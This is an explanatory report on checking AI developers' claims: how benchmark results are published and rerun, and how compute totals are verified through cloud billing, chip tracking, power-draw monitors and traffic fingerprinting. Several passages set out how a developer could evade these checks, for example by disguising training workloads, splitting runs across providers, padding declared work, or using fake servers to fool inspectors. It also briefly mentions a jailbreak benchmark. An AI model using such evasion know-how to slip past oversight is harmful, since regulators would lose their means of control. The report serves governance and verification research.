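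*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious plan, a prototype called PeerBench, and compares it to a supervised exam. The questions stay secret until the test, and every model runs in the same closed environment, which logs and signs the model's inputs and outputs. Question writers publish hashes of the questions and answers beforehand and later reveal a random selection, so others can check that nobody changed them after seeing the results. Because the hashes don't stop a developer from withholding a bad score, the platform also has to publish a result for every model that enters.

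Yang and Chen suggest that a leaderboard could also ask each developer how many variants it tested and how it chose them, but they note that declaring a number doesn't prove it is correct. They mention another option that doesn't require a count, in which the developer picks its winner on one set of questions and the leaderboard then scores that winner on fresh ones. Luck on the first set can't carry over to the second, so the new score is fair however many variants the developer tried. As with Arena's new votes, the losing variants stay hidden.

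### Results for each task

If a developer publishes whether its model passed or failed each task, anyone can count the tasks, recompute the score and compare the model with another on the tasks they share. With such a list for GPT-5, for example, a rival developer that had run all 500 tasks could compare its own model with GPT-5 on the 477 tasks used to test GPT-5.

Publishing the result for each task also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose one model solves 375 of 500 tasks and another solves 390. From the totals alone, the gap of three percentage points has a standard error of about 2.7 points. If the task results show that the second model alone solved 40 tasks and the first alone solved 25, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, because the tasks on which the models agree no longer add uncertainty. Yang and Chen could carry out their audit only because the Open LLM Leaderboard had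 results for each question, covering 395 models and 28,659 questions.

Full transcripts reveal more than a list of passes and failures. Epoch AI publishes logs that show the prompt it used, which helps readers spot a model that failed because of a broken tool. But publishing transcripts can put questions and solutions on the internet, where later models may train on them. Publishing only passes and failures carries much less of this risk.

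Neither kind of publication exposes a run that the developer left out entirely.

### Detailed results for a few trusted readers

Some evaluation details are too dangerous to publish. The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark tests whether carefully designed prompts can make a model ignore its safety rules. MLCommons, an industry group, withholds the exact prompts, templates and code because they would help people misuse models. It reserves the underlying evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026).

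The report discloses that its results cover only eleven of the benchmark's twelve kinds of attack, because the automatic grader couldn't judge the twelfth properly. If all twelve carry equal weight, a twelfth of the results is missing. Even without seeing any prompts, readers can calculate that the full rate of unsafe answers lies in a range 8.3 percentage points wide.

Controlled access lets an auditor check the grading. An auditor who also has an independent list of attacks and runs can look for unreported exclusions.

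It also matters who has access to the questions beforehand. Epoch AI organised the writing of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. Branford and Kraft report that both organisations kept the partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised the model's result on the benchmark as a breakthrough. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Nothing in this account suggests that the score was false, but readers could not consider the relationship when they first saw it.

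### When outsiders run the test again

Outsiders can check a reported result most directly by repeating the test. When the set-up is the same, the results tend to agree. The compressed model in the Attestable Audits prototype scored 51.4% inside the enclave and 52.6% outside it on the same number of processor cores, a difference well within what chance could produce on 500 questions.

Outsiders seldom have the developer's exact set-up, so their scores can differ greatly from the developer's. Google reported a score of 71.8% for a Gemini model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) reports that another team got 65.22%, although both gave the model five worked examples first. With about 14,000 questions, the standard error of each score is only about 0.4 points, so chance can't explain the gap. It could have come from different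 prompts, different grading, a different version of the model or an omission, and outsiders can't tell which from the two scores alone.

The worst-case range can sometimes show that omitted tasks don't fully explain a gap between two scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 mini scored 71.0% on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The model scored 59.9% on a leaderboard run by the benchmark's developers, which gives models only a basic tool for running commands. Counting all 23 omitted tasks as failures would lower OpenAI's figure only to 67.7%. At least 7.8 points of the 11.1-point gap must therefore have another cause, most likely differences in the tools, the prompt or the amount of reasoning allowed.

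Similarly, Schnabl and colleagues measured a score of 58.9% for the uncompressed Llama model, while Meta had reported 66.7%. They attribute the difference to the prompt, because Meta's included five worked examples and theirs had none.

An outside tester can also get a lower score than the developer because its set-up is worse. When Epoch AI upgraded its software and raised its limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the same models scored significantly higher. A low score in an earlier rerun could therefore have been due to Epoch AI's set-up. To settle such disagreements, both sides have to publish their prompts, tools and limits, which developers rarely do in full.

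Models can also change after release, so a rerun in September may test a different model from the one the developer tested in July. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, according to a study that Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite. They built GardenBench to catch such changes by running about 100 everyday tasks on leading models each day, for less than $50. Over two weeks in August 2026, the three best models frequently swapped places, though some of this was probably chance, since a single answer changes the score by about a point.

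### Results that nobody published

Rerunning an evaluation can't recover the records of the developer's original runs, so outsiders can't tell whether the developer reported its only score or the best of several. Suppose a developer reports 78% for a model whose true rate is 75%, and outsiders repeat the test many times and get an average of 75%. The developer may have run the test ten times and published the best score, or it may have run it once and been lucky, which would happen about one time in fifteen.

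If a developer tests its model on twelve benchmarks and publishes the best eight results, outsiders can run the other four and discover that the model does badly on them, but they won't learn that the developer already knew. This may not matter much for an ordinary coding test, since the buyer has the information either way. It matters a great deal if the missing result was a warning that the model could help someone make a weapon, because the developer may have had a duty to act on it.

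Readers can sometimes spot a missing result by comparing a release with earlier ones. If a developer reported a benchmark for five models in a row and omits it for the sixth, readers can ask why. OpenAI answered that question in advance when it explained why it was dropping SWE-bench Verified. This comparison doesn't help with benchmarks that the developer has never reported.

Outsiders also can't rerun a test without access to the model. They could test the version of Llama 4 that Meta released, but not the private variants that Arena removed after testing. The only evidence about those variants is in Meta's and Arena's records.

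## What does a developer's compute total include, and who else can confirm it?

A *compute total* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer says it used to train a model. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, so other companies that make, house or power those chips have some evidence about the total. By contrast, a developer can run an evaluation without anyone outside the company knowing.

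Governments use these totals to decide which models to regulate, so a developer near a legal threshold benefits from underreporting. It can do this just by leaving some computation out of the total.

### Two ways to calculate the total

The first way uses the size of the model and of its training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to run the model, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With $P$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total is

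$$C \approx 6PD.$$

A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many large models use only a fraction of their parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion per token, putting the full trillion into the formula makes the total 20 times too high.

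The second way starts from the hardware. If $N$ chips run for $L$ seconds, each with a peak speed of $H$ operations per second, and they achieve a fraction $U$ of that speed on average, the total is

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U.$$

Suppose the developer trained the same model on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Each chip's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second, and the developer achieved 35% of it. Multiplying these numbers gives about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations again.

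Both formulas appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to apply the EU's AI Act. One of the examples shows that the utilisation, $U$, can affect whether a model counts as general-purpose. For an image model that used 200,000 chip-hours, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at about $10^{23}$ operations. The guidelines treat models above that level as general-purpose, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). The unrounded figure is $1.08 \times 10^{23}$, just above the threshold, but at 40% utilisation it would have been $8.6 \times 10^{22}$, just below it.

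*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses comparing the two calculations as one of several checks. If the developer in the example claimed to have used only 10 trillion tokens, the first formula would give $6 \times 10^{24}$. That would mean the developer's chips had achieved only 23% of their peak speed, and a verifier could ask why. But the two calculations will still agree if the developer leaves a whole training run out of both.

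### Operations the model needs and operations the chips perform

A developer and a verifier can also get different totals for the same run even when both are honest, because the formula $6PD$ counts only the operations that training requires in principle, and chips usually perform more.

One reason is *recomputation*. Training produces many intermediate results that are needed again later. To save memory, developers often discard them and calculate them a second time. Recalculating all of them adds two operations per parameter per token, which raises the total from $6PD$ to $8PD$, or from $9 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ in the example. If hardware failures then force the developer to repeat an eighth of the work, the chips perform $1.35 \times 10^{25}$ operations, 1.5 times as many as training the model required.

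The utilisation changes in the same proportion. The chips used 35% of their peak capacity for operations the model needed, and 52.5% when all operations are counted. A verifier who multiplies the chip-hours by 52.5% gets a total above $10^{25}$, while the developer's is below it. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations could pose a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as risk assessments and incident reports.

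The Commission lets developers leave out recomputation, so the developer's figure is the right one for this purpose. The guidelines don't mention work lost to hardware failures, but they generally count computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, which lost work didn't. A verifier therefore has to find out which kinds of operation a total counts before concluding that anything is missing.

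Number format can cause a similar misunderstanding. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A verifier who assumes the wrong format could get the total wrong by about a factor of two.

### What the rules let a developer leave out

For the $10^{25}$ threshold, the guidelines ask developers to count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

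| Work | Does it count towards the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating training data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
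| Training a "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Recomputation to save memory | No |

Suppose the developer used $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations for its main run, $0.8 \times 10^{24}$ for fine-tuning, and $0.6 \times 10^{24}$ to generate private training data, of which it kept only the best tenth. The correct total is $1.04 \times 10^{25}$. If it counted only the samples it kept, it would report $9.86 \times 10^{24}$ and appear to be below the threshold. The guidelines rule this out with a similar example, in which a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten has to count all 100.

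If the developer also spent $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations on failed experiments, it is allowed to leave them out. But it has to count a failed run if it starts the next run from that run's weights. An outsider who sees only that the chips were busy can't tell these cases apart, so the developer could label work it should have counted as "failed experiments".

The exception for parent models may be the largest. A model trained on a parent's answers can have a compute total below $10^{25}$ even if training the parent took $10^{26}$.

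According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model through further training takes on a provider's duties only if the further training uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For a model that took $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, the threshold is $3 \times 10^{24}$.

Work on rented chips counts whenever the same work would count on the developer's own chips, because the hardware formula covers all the chips the developer used and none of the exceptions depends on who owns them.

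The guidelines also accept estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. An estimate of $9 \times 10^{24}$ is therefore compatible with a true total of up to $1.17 \times 10^{25}$. The margin allows for honest uncertainty, such as when a developer has to estimate before training ends. Developers must document their assumptions, but it would still be hard to prove that a developer just below the threshold had chosen its assumptions to keep the estimate there.

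California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ operations. Its definition counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention data generation, failed runs or a permitted margin of error, so a developer has more room to interpret it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses $10^{26}$.

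Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and fine them for incomplete or misleading answers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August, about safety, security, copyright and training data. It could use the same power to ask how a developer arrived at its compute total. But the developer would supply the documents, and the Commission would need someone else's records to check whether they were complete.

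### What a cloud provider can see

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what these providers know about their customers' work without reading any code or data. They interviewed six providers and studied the privacy policies of several large and small ones.

| Information | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
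|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and network traffic within the cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but probably at the cost of slower work |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, but probably at the cost of slower work |
| Code, training data and model settings | No | – |

The provider can set an upper limit on a training run's compute from billing records alone. The developer in the example rented 10,000 chips for 30 days. At full speed, those chips could have performed $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations in that time, so no training run on them could have used more. If the provider also knows that the chips ran at 52.5% of their peak speed, it can lower the limit to $1.35 \times 10^{25}$.

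Chip-hours alone don't show what the customer did, since the same number could have gone into training one large model, training ten small ones or running a public chatbot. Providers may be able to tell these apart from patterns of activity, because large training runs keep thousands of chips steadily busy and exchange little data with the internet. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, a program identified which of ten types of model an AI job involved with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly ran the jobs in such studies themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and a customer with something to hide could alter the pattern. Honest customers would also have reason to object if one accusation in twenty were wrong.

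Billing records are good evidence partly because the developer and the provider have opposite incentives, as an employer and an employee do when both report the same wages to a tax authority. A developer that wants a low compute total would like the provider to record fewer hours, but the provider would then earn less.

This argument fails if the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners. Google trains models in its own data centres, while OpenAI has had close financial ties with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and they recommend more outside scrutiny. A developer that owns all its chips may have no independent billing record.

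### Auditing the computation that providers supply

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes using these records for regular audits. It is a guide for policymakers who want to enforce US export controls on AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau might one day let foreign cloud providers buy American chips only if they limit how much computation they sell to certain customers, and it would then need to check that the providers kept to those limits.

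Under the proposal, a provider collects its billing records and its logs of which customer had which chips. It then calculates each customer's total with the hardware formula. If it can't measure utilisation, it uses a default value or estimates it from power consumption. Next, it adds up all of a customer's jobs and compares the sum with the hours it billed. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to the bureau or an accredited auditor.

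Comparing the listed jobs with billed hours helps show whether the list is complete. If a customer paid for 7.2 million chip-hours and the listed jobs account for only 6 million, the other 1.2 million need an explanation. Estimating operations from chip-hours with a default utilisation rate is much less reliable. An audit that assumed 35% when the chips ran at 52.5% would miss a third of the operations.

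The provider also becomes an intermediary, because it reports totals from records that the bureau doesn't see in full. It could leave out a favoured customer or an entire cluster, along with the matching bills. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods depend to some degree on documents that a company could falsify. They rate the audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and suggest limiting them to large customers in high-risk countries.

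The audits would measure the computation a customer received, regardless of how it was used, which suits a limit on sales. To check a training total, an auditor would also have to find out how much of the computation went into training and which parts the rules exclude.

### When a customer uses several providers

Reaching $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days takes about 38,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. (Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000, but a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip gives the lower figure.) Suppose a developer rents that many chips for 30 days from each of three providers in turn, copying the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider supplies about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so none would see a customer above the threshold, even if all three kept perfect records and passed an audit.

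Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer uses compute, as well as the total. A customer with 38,000 chips can reach $10^{26}$ operations in three months, and any one of the three providers could notice that rate in the first week.

The rate is less helpful if the developer uses many providers at once. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work together on one model, perhaps with as few as 5,000 chips each. Eight sites of that size would be enough in this example. Each provider would then see about an eighth of both the total and the rate, and would have little reason to suspect anything.

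The providers could detect the run by pooling their records and adding up each customer's use. Avellar and Grunewald compare this to the way banks share information to detect fraud. The providers would have to recognise the same customer in each other's records, which is difficult if the developer rents through subsidiaries or resellers. They would also all have to take part, because the total would leave out any compute rented from a provider that didn't.

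Pooling would also expose commercial secrets. Records of chip use can reveal when a developer starts a large training run and roughly how big it is. Some providers build competing models and would learn about their rivals' plans. Sharing across borders could also conflict with privacy law. For other checks, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. That would limit the exposure but wouldn't work here, because each provider sees nothing suspicious until it knows what the others have seen.

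A regulator could collect the records itself, so competitors never see them, but it would hold a very sensitive database. With secret sharing, as in Prio, the regulator would learn only each customer's total. But that total would be correct only if all the servers were honest, and a provider could still underreport.

### Estimates from chip sales, power and satellite images

Without any provider's records, outsiders can still estimate how many chips a developer has. Suppose a developer says that a 90-day training run at its new data centre used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Outsiders assume the chips are H100s, they ran at 30–50% of their peak speed, and between half and all of them were used for this run.

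The estimate then depends on the evidence for the number of chips. Sales records might suggest 60,000 to 90,000. If the local utility says it supplies 100 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.2 to 1.6 kilowatts including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site can power about 62,500 to 83,300 chips. An analyst looking at satellite images of the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines might be able to tell only that the site uses between 50 and 200 megawatts.

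| Evidence | Number of chips | Operations in 90 days | Highest estimate ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | 60,000–90,000 | 0.7–3.5 × $10^{26}$ | 5 |
| Known power supply | 62,500–83,300 | 0.7–3.2 × $10^{26}$ | 4 |
| Satellite images | 31,250–166,700 | 0.4–6.4 × $10^{26}$ | 18 |

All three ranges include $10^{26}$, so none settles whether the developer is telling the truth. The lower ends are also weak evidence, because they are based on the assumption that at least half of the chips were used for this run. If most were being used to answer customers' questions instead, the true figure could be far lower. A different model of chip would shift all the estimates.

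The upper ends are more useful, at least for smaller developers. A company with 5,000 H100s running at full speed could perform $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 90 days, so it couldn't have reached $10^{26}$ unless it also used chips elsewhere.

Sales records don't reliably show where chips end up. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, who pass them on to numerous small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. To deceive inspectors, they allegedly set up non-working copies with serial-number stickers in place of the servers they had already shipped. If so, an inspector who relied on the paperwork or a quick count would have placed the chips in the wrong country.

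Even so, Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could begin counting at the factory. A developer could avoid satellite detection by spreading its chips over many ordinary-looking buildings.

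## Can physical measurements show that a compute total is complete?

An inspector with access to a developer's data centre can learn much more than they could from sales records or satellite images. They can use *compute accounting*, which applies the logic of a nuclear plant's material balance to chips.

The verifier measures all the work a set of chips did over some period, checks the declared work, and subtracts it from the total. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few unexplained chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are left for a forbidden training run, so the remainder doesn't have to be zero. Because the total comes from a physical measurement, the developer can't lower it by leaving a training run out of its records.

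Nobody can tell from outside how many operations a chip has performed. Its utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to account for the compute despite this.

| Method | What the verifier measures | How much of it the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation) |
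| Power | Operations, inferred from electricity use | Declared operations × (operations performed ÷ operations needed) |
| Physical signatures | Chip-hours | Chip-hours whose measurements match declared work |

### Chip-hours at an assumed utilisation

The developer in the earlier example trained a model on 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Electricity meters on the servers can confirm that figure. The training needed $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and an H100 running at full speed performs about $3.56 \times 10^{18}$ an hour. At the utilisation the developer really achieved, 35%, the declared run explains

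$$\frac{9 \times 10^{24}}{3.56 \times 10^{18} \times 0.35} \approx 7.2 \text{ million chip-hours},$$

which is all of them.

But the verifier has only the developer's word for the 35%. If better software could have reached 50%, the same training would have taken 5.1 million chip-hours and left 2.1 million for something else. A cautious verifier therefore assumes 50% and finds 30% of the chip-hours unexplained, enough for $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, even though this developer is honest.

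Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation achievable in practice for that kind of work, which limits such false alarms. The verifier could also help an inefficient developer reach that level. That seems feasible for training, where they say about 50% is already common.

### Operations inferred from power

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier can instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity supply:

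$$N = \int P(t)\, e(t)\, dt.$$

Here $P(t)$ is the power in watts at time $t$, and $e(t)$ is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. A meter measures $P$, but $e$ is hard to determine. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100. One operation on 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. A kilowatt-hour could therefore power anywhere from $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ of these operations. Across all the number formats tested, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 25.

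Power also reflects all the operations the chips performed, which in the example came to $1.35 \times 10^{25}$, or 1.5 times the declared figure. The verifier has to decide how large a ratio to accept. A ratio of 4/3, which allows for full recomputation, covers $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The developer would have to explain the other $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ with its records of hardware failures. A ratio of 1 is the most cautious choice, but a developer could meet it only by avoiding recomputation, which would make training substantially less efficient.

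### Matching physical signatures

Different kinds of work produce different patterns in a chip's power draw and network traffic. The verifier can run the declared work on similar chips of its own to learn what pattern to expect, then count the hours in which the developer's chips showed that pattern. If 97% of the 7.2 million chip-hours match, 216,000 remain unexplained.

With this method, the verifier doesn't have to guess the utilisation. But a matching pattern is only evidence about the kind of work, and Baker and colleagues list the imitation of signatures as an open research question. As with the other two methods, the verifier has to check separately that the declared work is real.

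### Rerunning part of the declared work

The usual proposal for this check is to repeat a random part of the work. During training, developers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the partly trained model. The verifier picks two consecutive checkpoints at random and retrains from the first with the declared code and data. The result should match the second. For a model that answers customers' questions, the verifier reruns a random sample of them.

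Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints, and 100 of them are false. A verifier who reruns 30 segments has about a 96% chance of picking at least one false one, using 3% of the compute of the original training.

The rerun needs the developer's secret weights and data, so it must happen somewhere both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" where the verifier provides and guards the chips while the developer controls what information leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

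Rerunning an honestly reported computation may not give exactly the same results, because they depend slightly on the type of chip and on random variation in the hardware. The verifier has to allow some difference, but not so much that a false record passes. Baker and colleagues cite some training experiments in which the random variation was small compared with the signs of a false declaration, but they describe those experiments as limited.

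Checking a random sample of segments is also unlikely to find a discrepancy that affects only one or two of them, so researchers have proposed tests that use less compute and can be run on every segment. One relies on models temporarily memorizing their most recent training data especially well. If a checkpoint shows no such memorization of the data the developer says it has just used, some part of the developer's report is wrong. Another test requires the developer to use a verifiably random data order. The second test doesn't work when a model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning.

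### Why padded declarations matter

A successful rerun shows that the declared code and data produce the declared result, but not that the work took as much computation as the developer says.

Suppose a developer's declared work took $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations but the developer declares $9 \times 10^{24}$. It could then run another $3 \times 10^{24}$ undeclared operations, and the balance would still show a remainder of zero. A developer near a legal threshold wants to understate its training total, but one hiding work from compute accounting wants to overstate its declared uses. Work that doesn't count towards the threshold, such as evaluations, therefore needs checking as carefully as the training run.

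Baker and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicate declarations, requiring the rerun to reproduce intermediate results as well as final ones, and searching the code for calculations that serve no purpose. They expect the code search to be the hardest.

### How much undeclared work can a power reading exclude?

Kimpson and colleagues quantify how well a power meter can limit undeclared work. They assume that the verifier has already confirmed the declared work, and ask how much more the chip could have done without using more energy than honest work might need. They express the answer, $\beta$, as a fraction of the declared capacity, which is the number of operations the chip could perform in the same period at its peak speed for the declared number format.

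Undeclared work has to fit within the uncertainty about energy and within the time that the declared work leaves free, so $\beta$ is the smaller of two limits:

$$\beta = \min\left[\, h\,\frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{r_u} + b,\;\; (1-h)\,\gamma \,\right].$$

Here $h$ is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work used. The energy per declared operation lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and $r_u$ is the least energy an undeclared operation could need. The term $b$ allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws apart from its calculations. The peak speed of undeclared operations relative to declared ones is $\gamma$, which is 2 here because an A100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

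With the measured values of 1.10, 2.19 and 0.51 picojoules, and $b$ of about 0.26, the worst case is a chip whose declared work uses 42% of its capacity. Both limits then give a $\beta$ of 1.16. A power reading therefore can't exclude undeclared work amounting to 116% of the declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because of the faster number format.)

A chip that is fully occupied with declared work has no time for anything else, so its $\beta$ is zero. Real training runs fall far short of full occupancy. With the same values, a chip at 52.5% utilisation, as in the earlier example, would have a $\beta$ of 0.95, not much better than the worst case.

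The bound of 1.16 combines several extremes that may never occur together, so it could be too pessimistic. But when Kimpson and colleagues ran undeclared work worth 41% of an A100's capacity in a test, the energy reading stayed within the limit for honest work. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

More information lowers the bound. Each row of this table keeps the conditions above it and adds another.

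| Condition | Upper bound on undeclared work, as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| The verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The verifier has rerun the declared work and measured its energy use | 34% |
| Undeclared operations need at least as much energy as those in two tested language-model workloads | 7.1% |
| The chip's other power use stays within a narrower range | 5.9% |

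The first big improvement depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which affects how much energy each operation takes. No method for observing clock speed from outside is ready for use, and without one the bound stays at about 100% even after a rerun. The 34% also assumes that the verifier's chips use almost the same energy per operation as the developer's. If the difference were larger, as it might be between manufacturers, the figure would be about 54%. The third condition is an assumption about what a developer would want to run, which the verifier can't confirm with a meter.

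All these figures come from the built-in energy counter of one chip model. An outside meter would also measure the energy used by cooling and lost in power conversion, which would loosen the bound.

### The same margin in a large data centre

Kimpson and colleagues don't offer a bound for more than one chip, but suppose, as an illustration, that the strictest bound held for an entire data centre. A site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second (about that of an H100), could perform about $3 \times 10^{27}$ operations in a year, and 5.9% of that is about $1.9 \times 10^{26}$. The meters could not rule out an undeclared training run of that size, which is nearly twice California's threshold of $10^{26}$.

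The margin over a year would fall below $10^{26}$ only if the site had fewer than about 54,000 chips. At the worst-case bound of 116%, the limit would be about 2,700 chips.

Longer observation doesn't help, because uncertainty about energy per operation creates an uncertainty in the compute estimate that grows in proportion to the total. Random meter errors average out over time, but Kimpson and colleagues already assume a perfect meter. Power readings can therefore make a balance based on other evidence more precise, but they can't show on their own that a large developer's compute total is complete.

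### Recognising undeclared training

Power measurements can also show what kind of work is running. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip during training, *inference* (running a finished model) and work unrelated to AI. Their published data include 930 ordinary recordings of five seconds each and 680 in which they tried to disguise the work. A program trained on labelled examples told the three kinds of work apart with 97% accuracy, even for families of models that were not in those examples. In the hardest disguised cases, it detected only 48–88% of training, though a second test raised this to at least 98%.

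*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. A verifier records the chip's supply current while it does only what the developer has declared, then raises an alarm whenever the current later departs from those recordings. Kimpson tested this on one H200, using a sensor clamped around a supply cable to record 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle.

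The test-day recordings included 188 usable episodes of undeclared training during declared inference, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

A method with a perfect score on 188 episodes could still miss up to about 1.6% of similar ones. The episodes also came from one day, one chip and one model with 168 million parameters. Frontier models are thousands of times larger and train on many chips at once.

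At the observed rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 alarms a day, so a large site would need some way to combine signals from many chips before sending an inspector. The rate is also not well established, because only about half an hour of the 8.8 was inference and the rest was idle time. There were no alarms during inference, but half an hour is so short that the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

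A cheaper alternative is one meter for the whole facility. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method that tracks this rhythm and tested it on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with false alarms in 1% of observations without training, which would still mean about three a day at each site. Over a full day, the method caught at least 87% of the hardest-to-detect runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

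These rates might not hold in a real data centre. The method also detects a repeating pattern rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can cause false positives.

### When the reference recordings are wrong

Kimpson's monitor depends completely on its recordings of declared work and can fail in two ways if they are wrong. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. A near-constant alarm makes the monitor useless, but the verifier can at least tell that something is wrong.

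With a different fault in the recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during declared work. The verifier would see the same result from a working monitor at an honest site. Recordings that include undeclared training can cause the same failure, so the verifier needs to witness the recording and make sure that only declared work is running.

The verifier can also test the monitor by having the chip run known training, much as a health ministry might use planted test records to check a disease count. The working monitor flagged 100% of this training and the one that had failed silently flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed the fault. But in another experiment, a faulty monitor still flagged more than 99% of the known training and missed all training of a less conspicuous kind. The test training therefore has to be about as hard to recognise as the training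 the verifier is worried about.

The recordings also need to cover several days. In a small exploratory check, a reference made from a few minutes of one day's work wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was also in alarm almost constantly during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but may have an innocent explanation.

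### Fingerprints of all traffic

A verifier could also monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world.

1. The device computes a hash of each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. They act as a commitment to all the traffic, and the developer has to keep the original data.
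2. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer supplies the matching data to a secure facility, where the verifier can't read them.
3. The facility checks the data against the hashes and reruns the declared computation to see whether it produces the same output.

The chance of detection follows the same formula as for planted test records. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is.

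Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Passive optical splitters give the developer a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the developer can confirm that only hashes leave. The verifier can likewise check that the developer hasn't altered the hashes.

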